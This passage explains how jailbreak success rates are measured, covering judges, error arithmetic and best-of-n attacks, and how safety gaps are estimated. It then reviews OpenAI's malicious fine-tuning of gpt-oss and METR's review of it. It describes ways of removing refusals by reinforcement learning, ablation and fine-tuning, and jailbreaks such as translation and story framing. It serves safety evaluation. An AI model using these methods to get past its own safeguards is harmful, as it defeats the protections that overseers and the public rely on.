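An attack success rate depends on how researchers decide which replies count as harmful. They have used refusal phrases, trained classifiers, language models and human readers, and these methods can give very different rates for the same replies. Even with an accurate rate, a developer deciding whether to release a model also has to consider what the attacked model can do, what people can already get elsewhere, and how much effort an attacker would make.

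### Refusals, empty answers and useful answers

The cheapest method is a keyword check, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrase. A model judge is a language model that reads the request and rates the reply, often using a rubric, a list of separate things to rate. In a dangerous field, experts can write the rubric, listing the facts or steps a useful answer needs, and mark the replies by hand. This approach is slow and expensive, but it is the best way to check whether the instructions would work, short of trying them.

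The right standard also depends on the type of harm, because instructions for a weapon are useful only if they are correct, while a threatening letter does harm as soon as someone sends it.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a claim that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. Most of the replies they got were vague or incoherent. They then built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests with a rubric for scoring the replies. A judge model decides whether the reply refuses and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5:

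score = (1 − refused) × (s + c − 2) / 8

*TamperBench* takes its harmfulness scores from StrongREJECT. "Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and every refusal scores 0. A compliant reply rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (4 + 2 − 2) / 8 = 0.5. A compliant reply with the lowest rating on both also scores 0, because an empty answer helps an attacker no more than a refusal does.

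To test the rubric, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies from four models under 17 jailbreaks. They took the median rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the correct score and compared several automatic scorers with it.

| Scorer | Average score minus human score | Average error, all replies | Average error, replies people rated above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
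| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |

The keyword check greatly overstated attack success. It also ranked the jailbreaks badly, with a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 0.846 for the rubric. The last column matters most for a release decision. The moderation tool's overall error looks moderate only because most replies were harmless, and it missed most of the harm in the rest. The rubric was also less accurate on harmful replies than it was overall.

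Souly and colleagues explain much of the exaggeration by showing that jailbreaks can make a model less capable. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model already trained to comply, so any drop in its scores had to come from worse answers. They also gave GPT-4o harmless MMLU questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that prevented the most refusals tended to damage the answers most.

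That result applies to attacks through the prompt. Ablation and fine-tuning often leave a model's test scores almost unchanged, so testers shouldn't expect the altered model's answers to be equally poor.

A high StrongREJECT score is weak evidence of danger. Souly and colleagues chose requests that anyone with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, which made the replies easy to grade and safe to publish. The score also depends on how convincing an answer is, and a fluent but wrong procedure can be very convincing.

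### Newer checks of judges

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on comparing unlike things or on measurements with low validity. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give examples of both problems. They tried eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways.

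Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by keyword check, 62.7% when scored by a trained classifier, and 2.7% when scored by a Qwen3 judge using the StrongREJECT rubric. The attack ranked first of eight under the first two scoring methods and last under the third. When the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase and may well mention the harmful subject.

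The classifier was sometimes stricter than the rubric. For an attack that hides the request in a fictional story, the success rate was 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the rubric. A tester can't correct the classifier's errors by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because they depend on the style of the replies.

The number of attempts also changed the results. On Vicuna, the story attack scored 32% with one reply per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 replies. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five replies, the story attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. This limit also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points, so the reversal isn't due to the number of replies alone.

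The study is small, and Nguyen and colleagues did not check their Qwen3 judge against independent human labels. They do not claim statistical significance, but the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is large enough that the choice of judge matters.

### How a small error rate distorts a small success rate

If a judge's error rates are known, simple arithmetic gives their effect on the result. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes the judge catches, and f the share of safe replies it wrongly flags:

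reported rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Suppose an attack actually succeeds on 2% of requests, and the judge catches every success but wrongly flags 5% of safe replies. The reported success rate is 1 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.9%. Out of 1,000 replies, the judge flags 69, of which 20 are harmful and 49 are safe.

A tester can correct the reported rate by solving the formula for α, but the result is sensitive to f. Assuming f is 4% gives a corrected rate of 3.0%, while assuming it is 6% gives about 1.0%. For rates this low, having people read every flagged reply is usually better.

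Missed successes matter more once an attack works well. If the true success rate is 90% and the judge detects only 80% of successes, the measured rate is about 72.5%, even with the same 5% false-alarm rate. A judge tested only on the original model, which mostly refuses, may therefore be unreliable on the attacked one.

Picking the best of many replies makes false alarms more likely. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 safe replies 39.5% of the time. A judge that is very accurate on single replies can therefore score an attack as succeeding on about 40% of requests when it succeeded on none.

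### Average attacks and the attacker's best attack

Testers usually run several attacks and have to combine the results. Suppose three attacks break 40, 50 and 30 of the same 100 requests. The average is 40, but an attacker can choose the best attack and break 50. An attacker who tries all three on every request breaks at least 50, and more if the weaker attacks succeed on requests where the best one fails. If their successes were independent, at least one would work on 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 79% of requests.

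In Souly and colleagues' tests, the best single jailbreak had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.74 on each of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Taking the best jailbreak for each request raised the averages to 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96, respectively. Some of the increase could come from judge errors, since the highest of 37 scores is more likely to be one the judge set too high.

The attacker also has to recognise the best answer. Anyone can tell a refusal from a reply, but someone without training in biology may not know which of three confident protocols is correct. The worst case per request is therefore a good estimate for attacks on refusals, but may be too pessimistic for tasks where the attacker can't check the answer. An average is still useful for showing how much an attacker would need to search, as long as the tester reports the worst case too.

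Testers can also read too much into a test in which no attack succeeds. If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each independent trial, the chance of no success in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, when none of n trials succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is about 3/n. This bound applies only to the kinds of request and attack tested, and it assumes independent trials, which an attacker who adapts after each failure isn't making.

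A 1% success rate also gives little protection when the attacker has a private copy and can keep asking. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 independent attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 their 50 requests with no jailbreak. With one reply per request, there were no successes under the rubric. With 100 replies per request, 50% of the requests had at least one success under the rubric, compared with about 42% in a person's informal reading of the replies.

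### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine compliance and knowledge in one measure. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

compliance rate × accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge

The safety gap is the difference in this measure between a model with its safeguards removed and the same model with them intact. Dombrowski and colleagues measured it in Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed refusals by ablation and by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, then measured compliance with a new set of open-ended dangerous requests and accuracy on WMDP. The 405-billion-parameter model was too large for their ablation software, so they only fine-tuned it.

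The Llama models' accuracy on biology rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. The table combines these accuracy figures with invented compliance rates of 4% before the attack and 90% after it.

| Model | Accuracy | With safeguards | Without safeguards | Safety gap |
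|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The real measurements followed the same pattern. With safeguards intact, the measure stayed below 0.05 for most Llama models regardless of size, though Llama 3.3 70B complied more often. Without safeguards, the measure increased with model size, and so did the gap between the results with and without safeguards. A developer who tested only the original models would have seen almost no difference between the smallest and the largest.

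The gap between a model's scores before and after an attack measures how much its refusals lowered the first score. It doesn't measure how dangerous the model is, because a highly capable model that never refuses would have a gap of zero.

The product is also a rough estimate. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that if a model is worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones about the same science, the estimate will be too high. An ideal test would use realistic dangerous questions with answers written by experts, but they know of no such public benchmark, and publishing one could be dangerous.

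Guessing scores about 25% on these questions, which also distorts the comparison between model sizes. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1 gives the smallest Llama model 0.40 and the largest 0.80. The largest model then scores twice as high as the smallest, compared with about 1.5 times in the raw scores.

Testers need to check that the attack hasn't damaged the model, and multiple-choice tests can miss such damage. Fine-tuning lowered the Llama models' scores for written answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although their WMDP scores barely changed. Ablation had almost no effect on the written answers. In *TamperBench*, a large drop on MMLU-Pro usually came with large drops on tests of writing, mathematics and programming, but a model's written answers could still get worse without a drop in its multiple-choice score.

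Testers must also judge how much damage to a model's general capabilities to allow in an attack. Raising *TamperBench*'s limit on lost MMLU-Pro score from a tenth to a fifth produced more harmful models. An attacker who needs help with one task may not care if the model gets worse at everything else.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools, while absolute risk is the total risk from what people could do with the released model. Suppose an attacked model answers 55 of 100 hazardous questions and the best existing open model, attacked equally hard, answers 54. A developer using a marginal test would probably publish the model, but one with an absolute limit of 50 answers would not.

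The case for a marginal test is that withholding a model denies the public its benefits but does little to stop attackers who can download one that is just as capable. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate, because testers can use the same questions and judge for both models, and many flaws in the test will affect both scores. An absolute limit requires someone to decide which score corresponds to an unacceptable chance of real harm, and nobody has good data on that. OpenAI and Thinking Machines have both compared their open-weight models with existing ones.

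The result depends heavily on the developer's choice of baseline. A closed model may be more capable than the new open one, but its provider can filter requests and ban users, so it offers an attacker less than its test scores suggest. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. A comparison with other open models avoids this problem if the testers also remove those models' safeguards.

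The main argument for an absolute limit is that small increases accumulate. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous capability, and five developers in turn each release a model that scores 3 points higher than the last.

| Release | Score | Rise over the previous best | Rise over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 52 | 3 | 12 |
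| 5 | 55 | 3 | 15 |

If each developer accepts a marginal increase of up to 5 points, all five models pass, even though together they raise the frontier by 15 points. An absolute limit of 50 would have blocked the fourth model. The individual increases may also be too small to detect. With 200 questions and scores near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 5 points if the results are independent, so a 3-point rise is hard to distinguish from noise, but a 15-point rise is not.

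A developer can reduce this problem by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of two years earlier. This would show the accumulated increase, but wouldn't determine how to respond to it. The fourth developer could still correctly say that cancelling its release would lower the frontier by only 3 points. An absolute limit works best when most developers observe it, while a marginal test makes most sense for one developer who can't influence the others. Relying on a marginal test alone seems unwise for harms so severe that a single success would be a catastrophe.

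### The attacker the test assumes

Under-elicitation means failing to draw out everything a model can do. It makes the model look safer than it is, and testers can't detect it from the score alone. A wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that the tester used a poor prompt, trained on weak examples or gave the model too little time to reason. Casper and colleagues use the term "capability overhangs" for abilities that default tests leave hidden.

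Under-elicitation can also distort a marginal comparison. Users may have spent a year learning how to get the best results from an older model, while the developer has had only a few weeks with the new one. If the older model scores 50 with well-tuned methods and the new one scores 51 with hasty ones, the real difference could be much larger than one point.

Every test rests on assumptions about the attacker's budget, data and skill, whether or not the tester states them. In this invented example, three testers attack the same model and ask it the same 100 questions.

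| Assumed attacker | What the tester tries | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with one GPU | Ablation | 30 |
| Small company | Fine-tuning on public scientific papers | 45 |
| Well-funded group with experts | Reinforcement learning, expert scoring and search tools | 60 |

With a limit of 50, the model passes two of the tests and fails the third. None of the testers made a mistake, but a developer who reports only the first result hasn't shown what a capable group could do. Assuming the strongest attacker isn't always appropriate either, because a group with its own experts and a large budget may have little need for the model. The most relevant attacker is probably one with enough resources to improve the model but too little expertise to do without it.

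Casper and colleagues note that an attack of several thousand fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a safeguard that withstands it may add little to an attacker's costs. They are unsure whether difficulty getting training data would hold attackers back. A test may overstate what most people could do if it gives the attacker an excellent dataset, or understate what an expert could do if it uses only public data.

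### Choices without an agreed standard

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues find no established procedure for testing a model under tampering. Testers don't agree on which attacks to include. Most research focuses on fine-tuning, but merging two models, storing the weights at lower precision, or training a second model to imitate the first can also weaken safeguards.

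Each attack also has many possible settings. Trying them all would take too much compute, and nobody yet knows which combinations a thorough test needs. The choice of training examples alone can decide whether an attack succeeds.

Researchers have no standard unit for an attacker's effort. They count tokens, training steps, computing power or working time, and a safeguard that looks strong when effort is measured in training steps can look weak when it is measured in dollars. Casper and colleagues say that two toolkits, including one by Dombrowski and colleagues, make attack tests easier to run, but that neither covers the full range of attacks or solves the problem of results being sensitive to settings.

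They also warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to build superficial safeguards that do well on whatever evaluation they choose. A developer who picks the attacks, judge, baseline and budget after seeing some results can usually find a combination that favours release. This would be harder if developers fixed these choices in writing before testing and let outsiders add their own attacks.

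## A developer's own test: OpenAI's gpt-oss and its outside review

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in 2025, it had to choose an attacker, a budget, a baseline and a set of tests. Wallace and colleagues at the company used a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security, then compared it with other models.

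They attacked only gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models. They used a near-final checkpoint, which they say had similar capabilities to the released model. OpenAI's model card gives results for the released version, so its figures don't exactly match the paper's.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, a model is rated High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to High, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did no malicious training for this, because gpt-oss was far from High in that category and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

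### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training on one. OpenAI did not publish the base checkpoint, so a real attacker would also have to start from a model that already reasons and refuses.

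The assumption that this attacker can't train such a model depends more on skill than on money. Training gpt-oss-120b took OpenAI 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour, also a seven-figure sum. Data, staff and failed experiments would add a lot to that cost. Still, a group with the full budget and enough expertise might not need gpt-oss.

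Wallace and colleagues point out that training a model for harmless work, such as general science or security research, could also make it better at dangerous tasks.

### How OpenAI trained the model

Wallace and colleagues removed refusals by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. After mild tuning of the training settings, the model refused nearly 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

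Before this training, the released gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe replies to between 97.9% and 99.3% of requests that contained known jailbreaks, depending on the topic, according to OpenAI's model card. A test through an API would have produced similar figures, and they would have been accurate for the unaltered model.

To make the model better at biology, the researchers trained it to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it biology tasks from public, internal and synthetic sources. Some tasks involved finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because gpt-oss had been furthest behind human experts there in early experiments. For computer security, they trained it to solve practice challenges in a terminal with standard security tools.

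OpenAI attacked gpt-oss with the same training system it uses for its own reasoning models, which few attackers could match. It described the method only in general terms and did not release the altered weights. OpenAI assumed a budget for the attacker but left estimates of what such an attack would cost for later work, so outsiders can't tell how much of the dangerous capability an attacker with less money could obtain.

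### Biology results

The largest change came on a set of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, so its score contained almost no information about what it knew. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline, which Wallace and colleagues put at roughly 20%.

The table compares the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent what an attacker might get from o3 by jailbreaking the model or splitting a harmful task into harmless parts.

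| Biology test | Task | Expert baseline | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about creating a threat | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
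| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly higher |

The expert baselines are calculated differently. The 80% is the score of the answers that experts chose most often, while the 36.4% is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI's model card also gives a median expert score of 42% on ProtocolQA, and every model in its comparison scored below that too.

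For TroubleshootingBench, a new test, scientists with doctorates wrote down protocols they had used in the laboratory, then described what would go wrong if someone made a particular mistake. The protocols were not online, so a model could not do well by remembering or looking up a published answer. The unaltered gpt-oss also did significantly better than its open rivals on this test, which means its lead didn't come only from the extra training.

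SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI's model card covers a wider set of SecureBio's work, including tasks for AI agents and manual red-teaming. It describes the fine-tuned model as less reliable than o3 and as having less depth. The claim that gpt-oss remained below o3 holds for most of OpenAI's own biology tests but less clearly for SecureBio's automated ones.

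In discussing the cybersecurity results, Wallace and colleagues explain that most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browser. The cost of the attack may therefore do little to protect the model, because removing refusals is cheap and the released model could already use a browsing tool. An attacker with much less money might get a good part of the same gain.

The researchers also ran the model several times on each question and took the most common answer. This did not improve its score on Tacit Knowledge, the only test for which they report the result.

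### Cybersecurity results

For computer security, Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately flawed program or system and retrieve a hidden string. They trained the model on 264 challenges and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model must link several steps into a complete attack.

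The researchers blocked websites that contained solutions and pages that mentioned a challenge's hidden string. They saw no cases of the model using the browser to cheat. Without these checks, the model might have scored higher just by finding answers that others had posted.

Training slightly raised the score on the professional challenges, but the new score was within the original's error bars. In OpenAI's model card, the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without hints.

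OpenAI's two documents disagree about whether hints helped. Wallace and colleagues write that the models scored 0% unless they received hints, while OpenAI's model card states that no model solved any scenario even with them. Slight differences between the gpt-oss versions can't fully explain this, because both statements cover all the models tested. The 0% without hints is the safer result to use. It shows that the models lacked important skills, but because every model scored zero, it doesn't show whether the training helped a little.

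### Why the cyber training added so little

Removing the model's refusals and training it to browse had helped most in biology, but did almost nothing in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused in the cybersecurity tests, so Wallace and colleagues had no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

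Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks. The model wasted time on slow commands, misread the output of its tools, guessed when it should have kept working, and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work with tools, and training it on 264 more challenges did not fix these weaknesses.

Other methods did no better. The researchers trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from an early internal version of o3, a stronger model. They also had gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best one. None of these methods raised the score by more than 4 percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

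These results are good evidence that a modest amount of extra training would not have made gpt-oss much better at hacking in 2025. They are weaker evidence about what a larger project could have done, especially because the training set contained no examples of real, previously unknown security flaws.

An attacker can also keep trying until something works. To estimate how far this would get, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of challenges the model solved at least once in *k* attempts:

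pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for how often a model repeats the same mistake. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and the model makes 16 attempts. If the attempts are independent, α is 1 and the formula gives 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. If α is 0.5, the 16 attempts count as only 4 independent ones, and the formula gives 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

The researchers fitted a formula to their data and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They call the estimate naive. The formula assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge. If it can't solve some of them, it would need more attempts to reach 75%, or would never reach it. OpenAI's model card describes 16 attempts per challenge. If the researchers fitted the formula to those same runs, their estimate is for more than 20 times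 as many attempts as they observed.

Whether 367 attempts would stop an attacker depends on the target. Someone searching a copy of open-source code for flaws can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing, but failed attempts on a live network may alert its defenders.

### Half as much biology data

OpenAI had tried to limit what gpt-oss learned about biology. Wallace and colleagues report that the company filtered the pretraining data for hazardous content, reusing filters from GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They then looked for evidence that the cut had worked.

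OpenAI tested the effect of cutting biology data from gpt-oss's training by comparing the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that did about as well on general tests but whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. OpenAI trained away o4-mini's refusals using the same data as for gpt-oss, then compared the two on biology. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse, but the two models did about equally well.

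This suggests that halving the biology data had little effect. That isn't very surprising, because a model that can learn a fact from 10 documents may still learn it from 5. The result can't show whether filtering works, since a filter is meant to remove every copy. Wallace and colleagues say only that o4-mini lacked the same reduction in biology data. If o4-mini's data went through the same filter as GPT-4o's, the comparison didn't test the filter.

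The two models may also differ in size, design and later training, any of which could have hidden an effect. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) provides stronger evidence for filtering because it compared otherwise identical models, though they were much smaller than gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that the result may be partly good news, because an attacker might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But they list as a limitation that restoring the documents OpenAI filtered out, which they did not try, could make the model more capable. Until someone tests this, the o4-mini comparison is little more than a reason to doubt the value of halving a dataset.

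### From the results to the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity, even after the malicious training. Wallace and colleagues did not try to make that decision, which they describe as a broader judgement that also considers threat models and available safeguards.

On marginal risk, OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most biology tests. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing and reduced gpt-oss's lead. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance. The two newer models came out too late for SecureBio's tests, so only OpenAI compared them with gpt-oss.

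Wallace and colleagues write in the abstract on OpenAI's website that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the version for the machine-learning conference ICLR, they write instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release was limited. The second wording is closer to what the experiments could establish, since comparing test scores can't determine how much added risk is acceptable.

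### How the limits bias the conclusion

The researchers did not give the rival open models the same malicious training or tools as gpt-oss. They used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get past the rivals' refusals, but Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks can also make answers worse. The comparison therefore probably overstates gpt-oss's advance over its rivals. This supports OpenAI's decision, because even so, gpt-oss showed only a small lead in biology.

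OpenAI also compared the unaltered gpt-oss, without a browser, with the unaltered rivals. This comparison is more even-handed, but it could hide a difference that appears only after an attack. Suppose gpt-oss and a rival both score 50 before an attack, and the same training raises gpt-oss to 60 and the rival to 52. Comparing the originals would miss the 8 points an attacker gains by using gpt-oss instead of the rival. Only running the same attack on both models would show which of these errors matters, and Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to do this for every model.

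Another weakness was the training data, which Wallace and colleagues describe as fairly small and incomplete. The researchers also used basic tools. Earlier studies had found that security agents do better when the software keeps track of progress and hands parts of a task to other agents. Better data and tools could only have raised the researchers' best score, so these limits make gpt-oss look safer than it is.

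Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so they could overstate or understate the danger. A model may find the mistake in a written protocol and still be of little help to a novice who contaminates every sample. It may also be good at a necessary step that none of the tests covers, in which case they understate the danger.

Using o3 as the benchmark makes the conclusion more reassuring than the evidence justifies. A score below o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI was right to classify o3 as below High, and OpenAI made that classification itself. In the company's own tests, o3 was close to the High threshold in biology. A few weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had begun treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that field.

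Comparing test scores also leaves out the controls OpenAI has over people using o3 but not over people running gpt-oss. An open-weight model slightly weaker than o3 could therefore be more useful to an attacker than o3.

Random error also makes small differences hard to interpret. TroubleshootingBench scores came from 52 questions, so a score of 30% has a standard error of about 6 points, and two models could differ by several points through luck. The one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge means very little. Noise can raise or lower a score, but it makes a small real increase easy to miss, which tends to favour a finding of no significant advance.

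Wallace and colleagues also note that test scores don't measure how easy a model is to run. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, while Kimi K2 is several times larger. Two models with the same biology score can therefore present different risks, and ignoring this difference makes gpt-oss's marginal risk look too low.

The other factor is how often a model makes things up. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers 78.2% of the time without a browser, compared with 75.0% for o4-mini. A novice who can't recognise a wrong answer would get less help from the model than its best results suggest, though a browser should reduce the errors.

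The paper also warns against relying on marginal risk alone, since small increases can add up. The evidence on gpt-oss is stronger for marginal risk than for absolute risk, because the unequal training mostly makes gpt-oss look riskier relative to other open models, while the limited data and the choice of o3 make its absolute capability look less worrying.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the malicious fine-tuning before the release: METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. In October, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an account of its review. It reviewed the method but did not attack the model.

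OpenAI initially gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, a different model from gpt-oss. It also held a one-hour question session for them. OpenAI took the reviewers' comments into account when it ran its gpt-oss experiments.

METR reports that each recommendation in its review had to concern catastrophic risk, improve either the elicitation or the tests, and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. The time limit ruled out recommending a months-long training project, which might be the best way to find out what a well-funded attacker could do. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

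OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker narrowed the review further. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights for others to improve. This is a normal way to use open weights, but it would have fallen outside OpenAI's threat model.

### What OpenAI changed, and what it declined to change

METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as highly urgent. It reports that OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 as adopted, but the categories in METR's table add up to 8. METR considers one recommendation, about the criteria for High, only partly addressed, which could explain the difference. Across all the reviewers, OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent.

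The most useful changes concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published protocols. METR explains that o3 had beaten expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. A flaw in ProtocolQA could therefore have changed how OpenAI classified a model. An earlier version had problems and overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models.

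OpenAI also added the training examples on protocol errors, and TroubleshootingBench as a second, uncontaminated test of the same skill. After these changes, gpt-oss still scored below the experts on both tests. The review made the most important negative result harder to dismiss, because OpenAI had now trained the model specifically for the skill it lacked.

METR also asked for refusal rates before and after the training, so that readers could tell whether a model was refusing to answer or unable to. OpenAI added results for a version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed. This lets readers see how much of each gain came from removing refusals and how much from the rest of the training.

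OpenAI did not adopt three highly urgent recommendations, which it doesn't attribute to particular reviewers. One was to let the model choose among several attempts in all the tests. After trying this in some of them, OpenAI expected it to add little. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that nothing else gave the same information.

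The remaining suggestion was to estimate how much an open-weight model could add by answering the requests that a closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so the calculation would reveal little. That is a fair point about those tasks, but it also means the tests can't measure how much a real attacker could gain by using a closed model for the innocent parts of a project and gpt-oss for the rest.

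### The thresholds OpenAI did not disclose

METR asked for clear criteria for when a model is High, such as which expert scores it would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic decision. When METR raised this again after publication, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had pre-registered them.

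The most serious weakness in the outside review is that outsiders don't know what OpenAI's thresholds were, so they can't confirm that OpenAI kept to them. Readers can check that gpt-oss scored below experts on some tests, but not whether those scores meet OpenAI's own standard for a model below High.

The review also took place under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a passage from its discussion of the missing criteria that described differences between the draft and the published paper. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. METR disclosed both the agreement and the edit, so readers can at least see where the account is incomplete.

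The review is good evidence that OpenAI improved its test and took many of the criticisms seriously, but much weaker evidence that the final result was right. SecureBio tested a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had fine-tuned. Neither OpenAI nor METR describes an outside group fine-tuning the model before release, so the estimate of what an attacker could achieve depended on one team's attempts.

### A yardstick from 2025

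The comparisons with o3 and with the open-weight models of mid-2025 are now out of date. When Wallace and colleagues wrote their paper, every model they had evaluated was well below High in cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at Critical, the level above High. With the right tools and access, that model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

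OpenAI has replaced o3 several times since, and its list of releases shows that it was rolling out GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide by October 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 have followed the open-weight DeepSeek and Kimi models in the original comparison. If a developer showed today that a new open-weight model was no better than o3 or DeepSeek R1-0528, that would be very little evidence about its marginal risk.

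The marginal risk from gpt-oss has probably fallen, because attackers can now download better models. But its weights remain available, and attackers can use newer training methods, better tools and examples written by stronger models. They may therefore be able to make gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI could in its 2025 test.

Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at the same pace. They thought developers would then need new ways to stop people from training models for dangerous tasks, and that society would need better defences against biological and cyber threats.

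## What other developers report having tested

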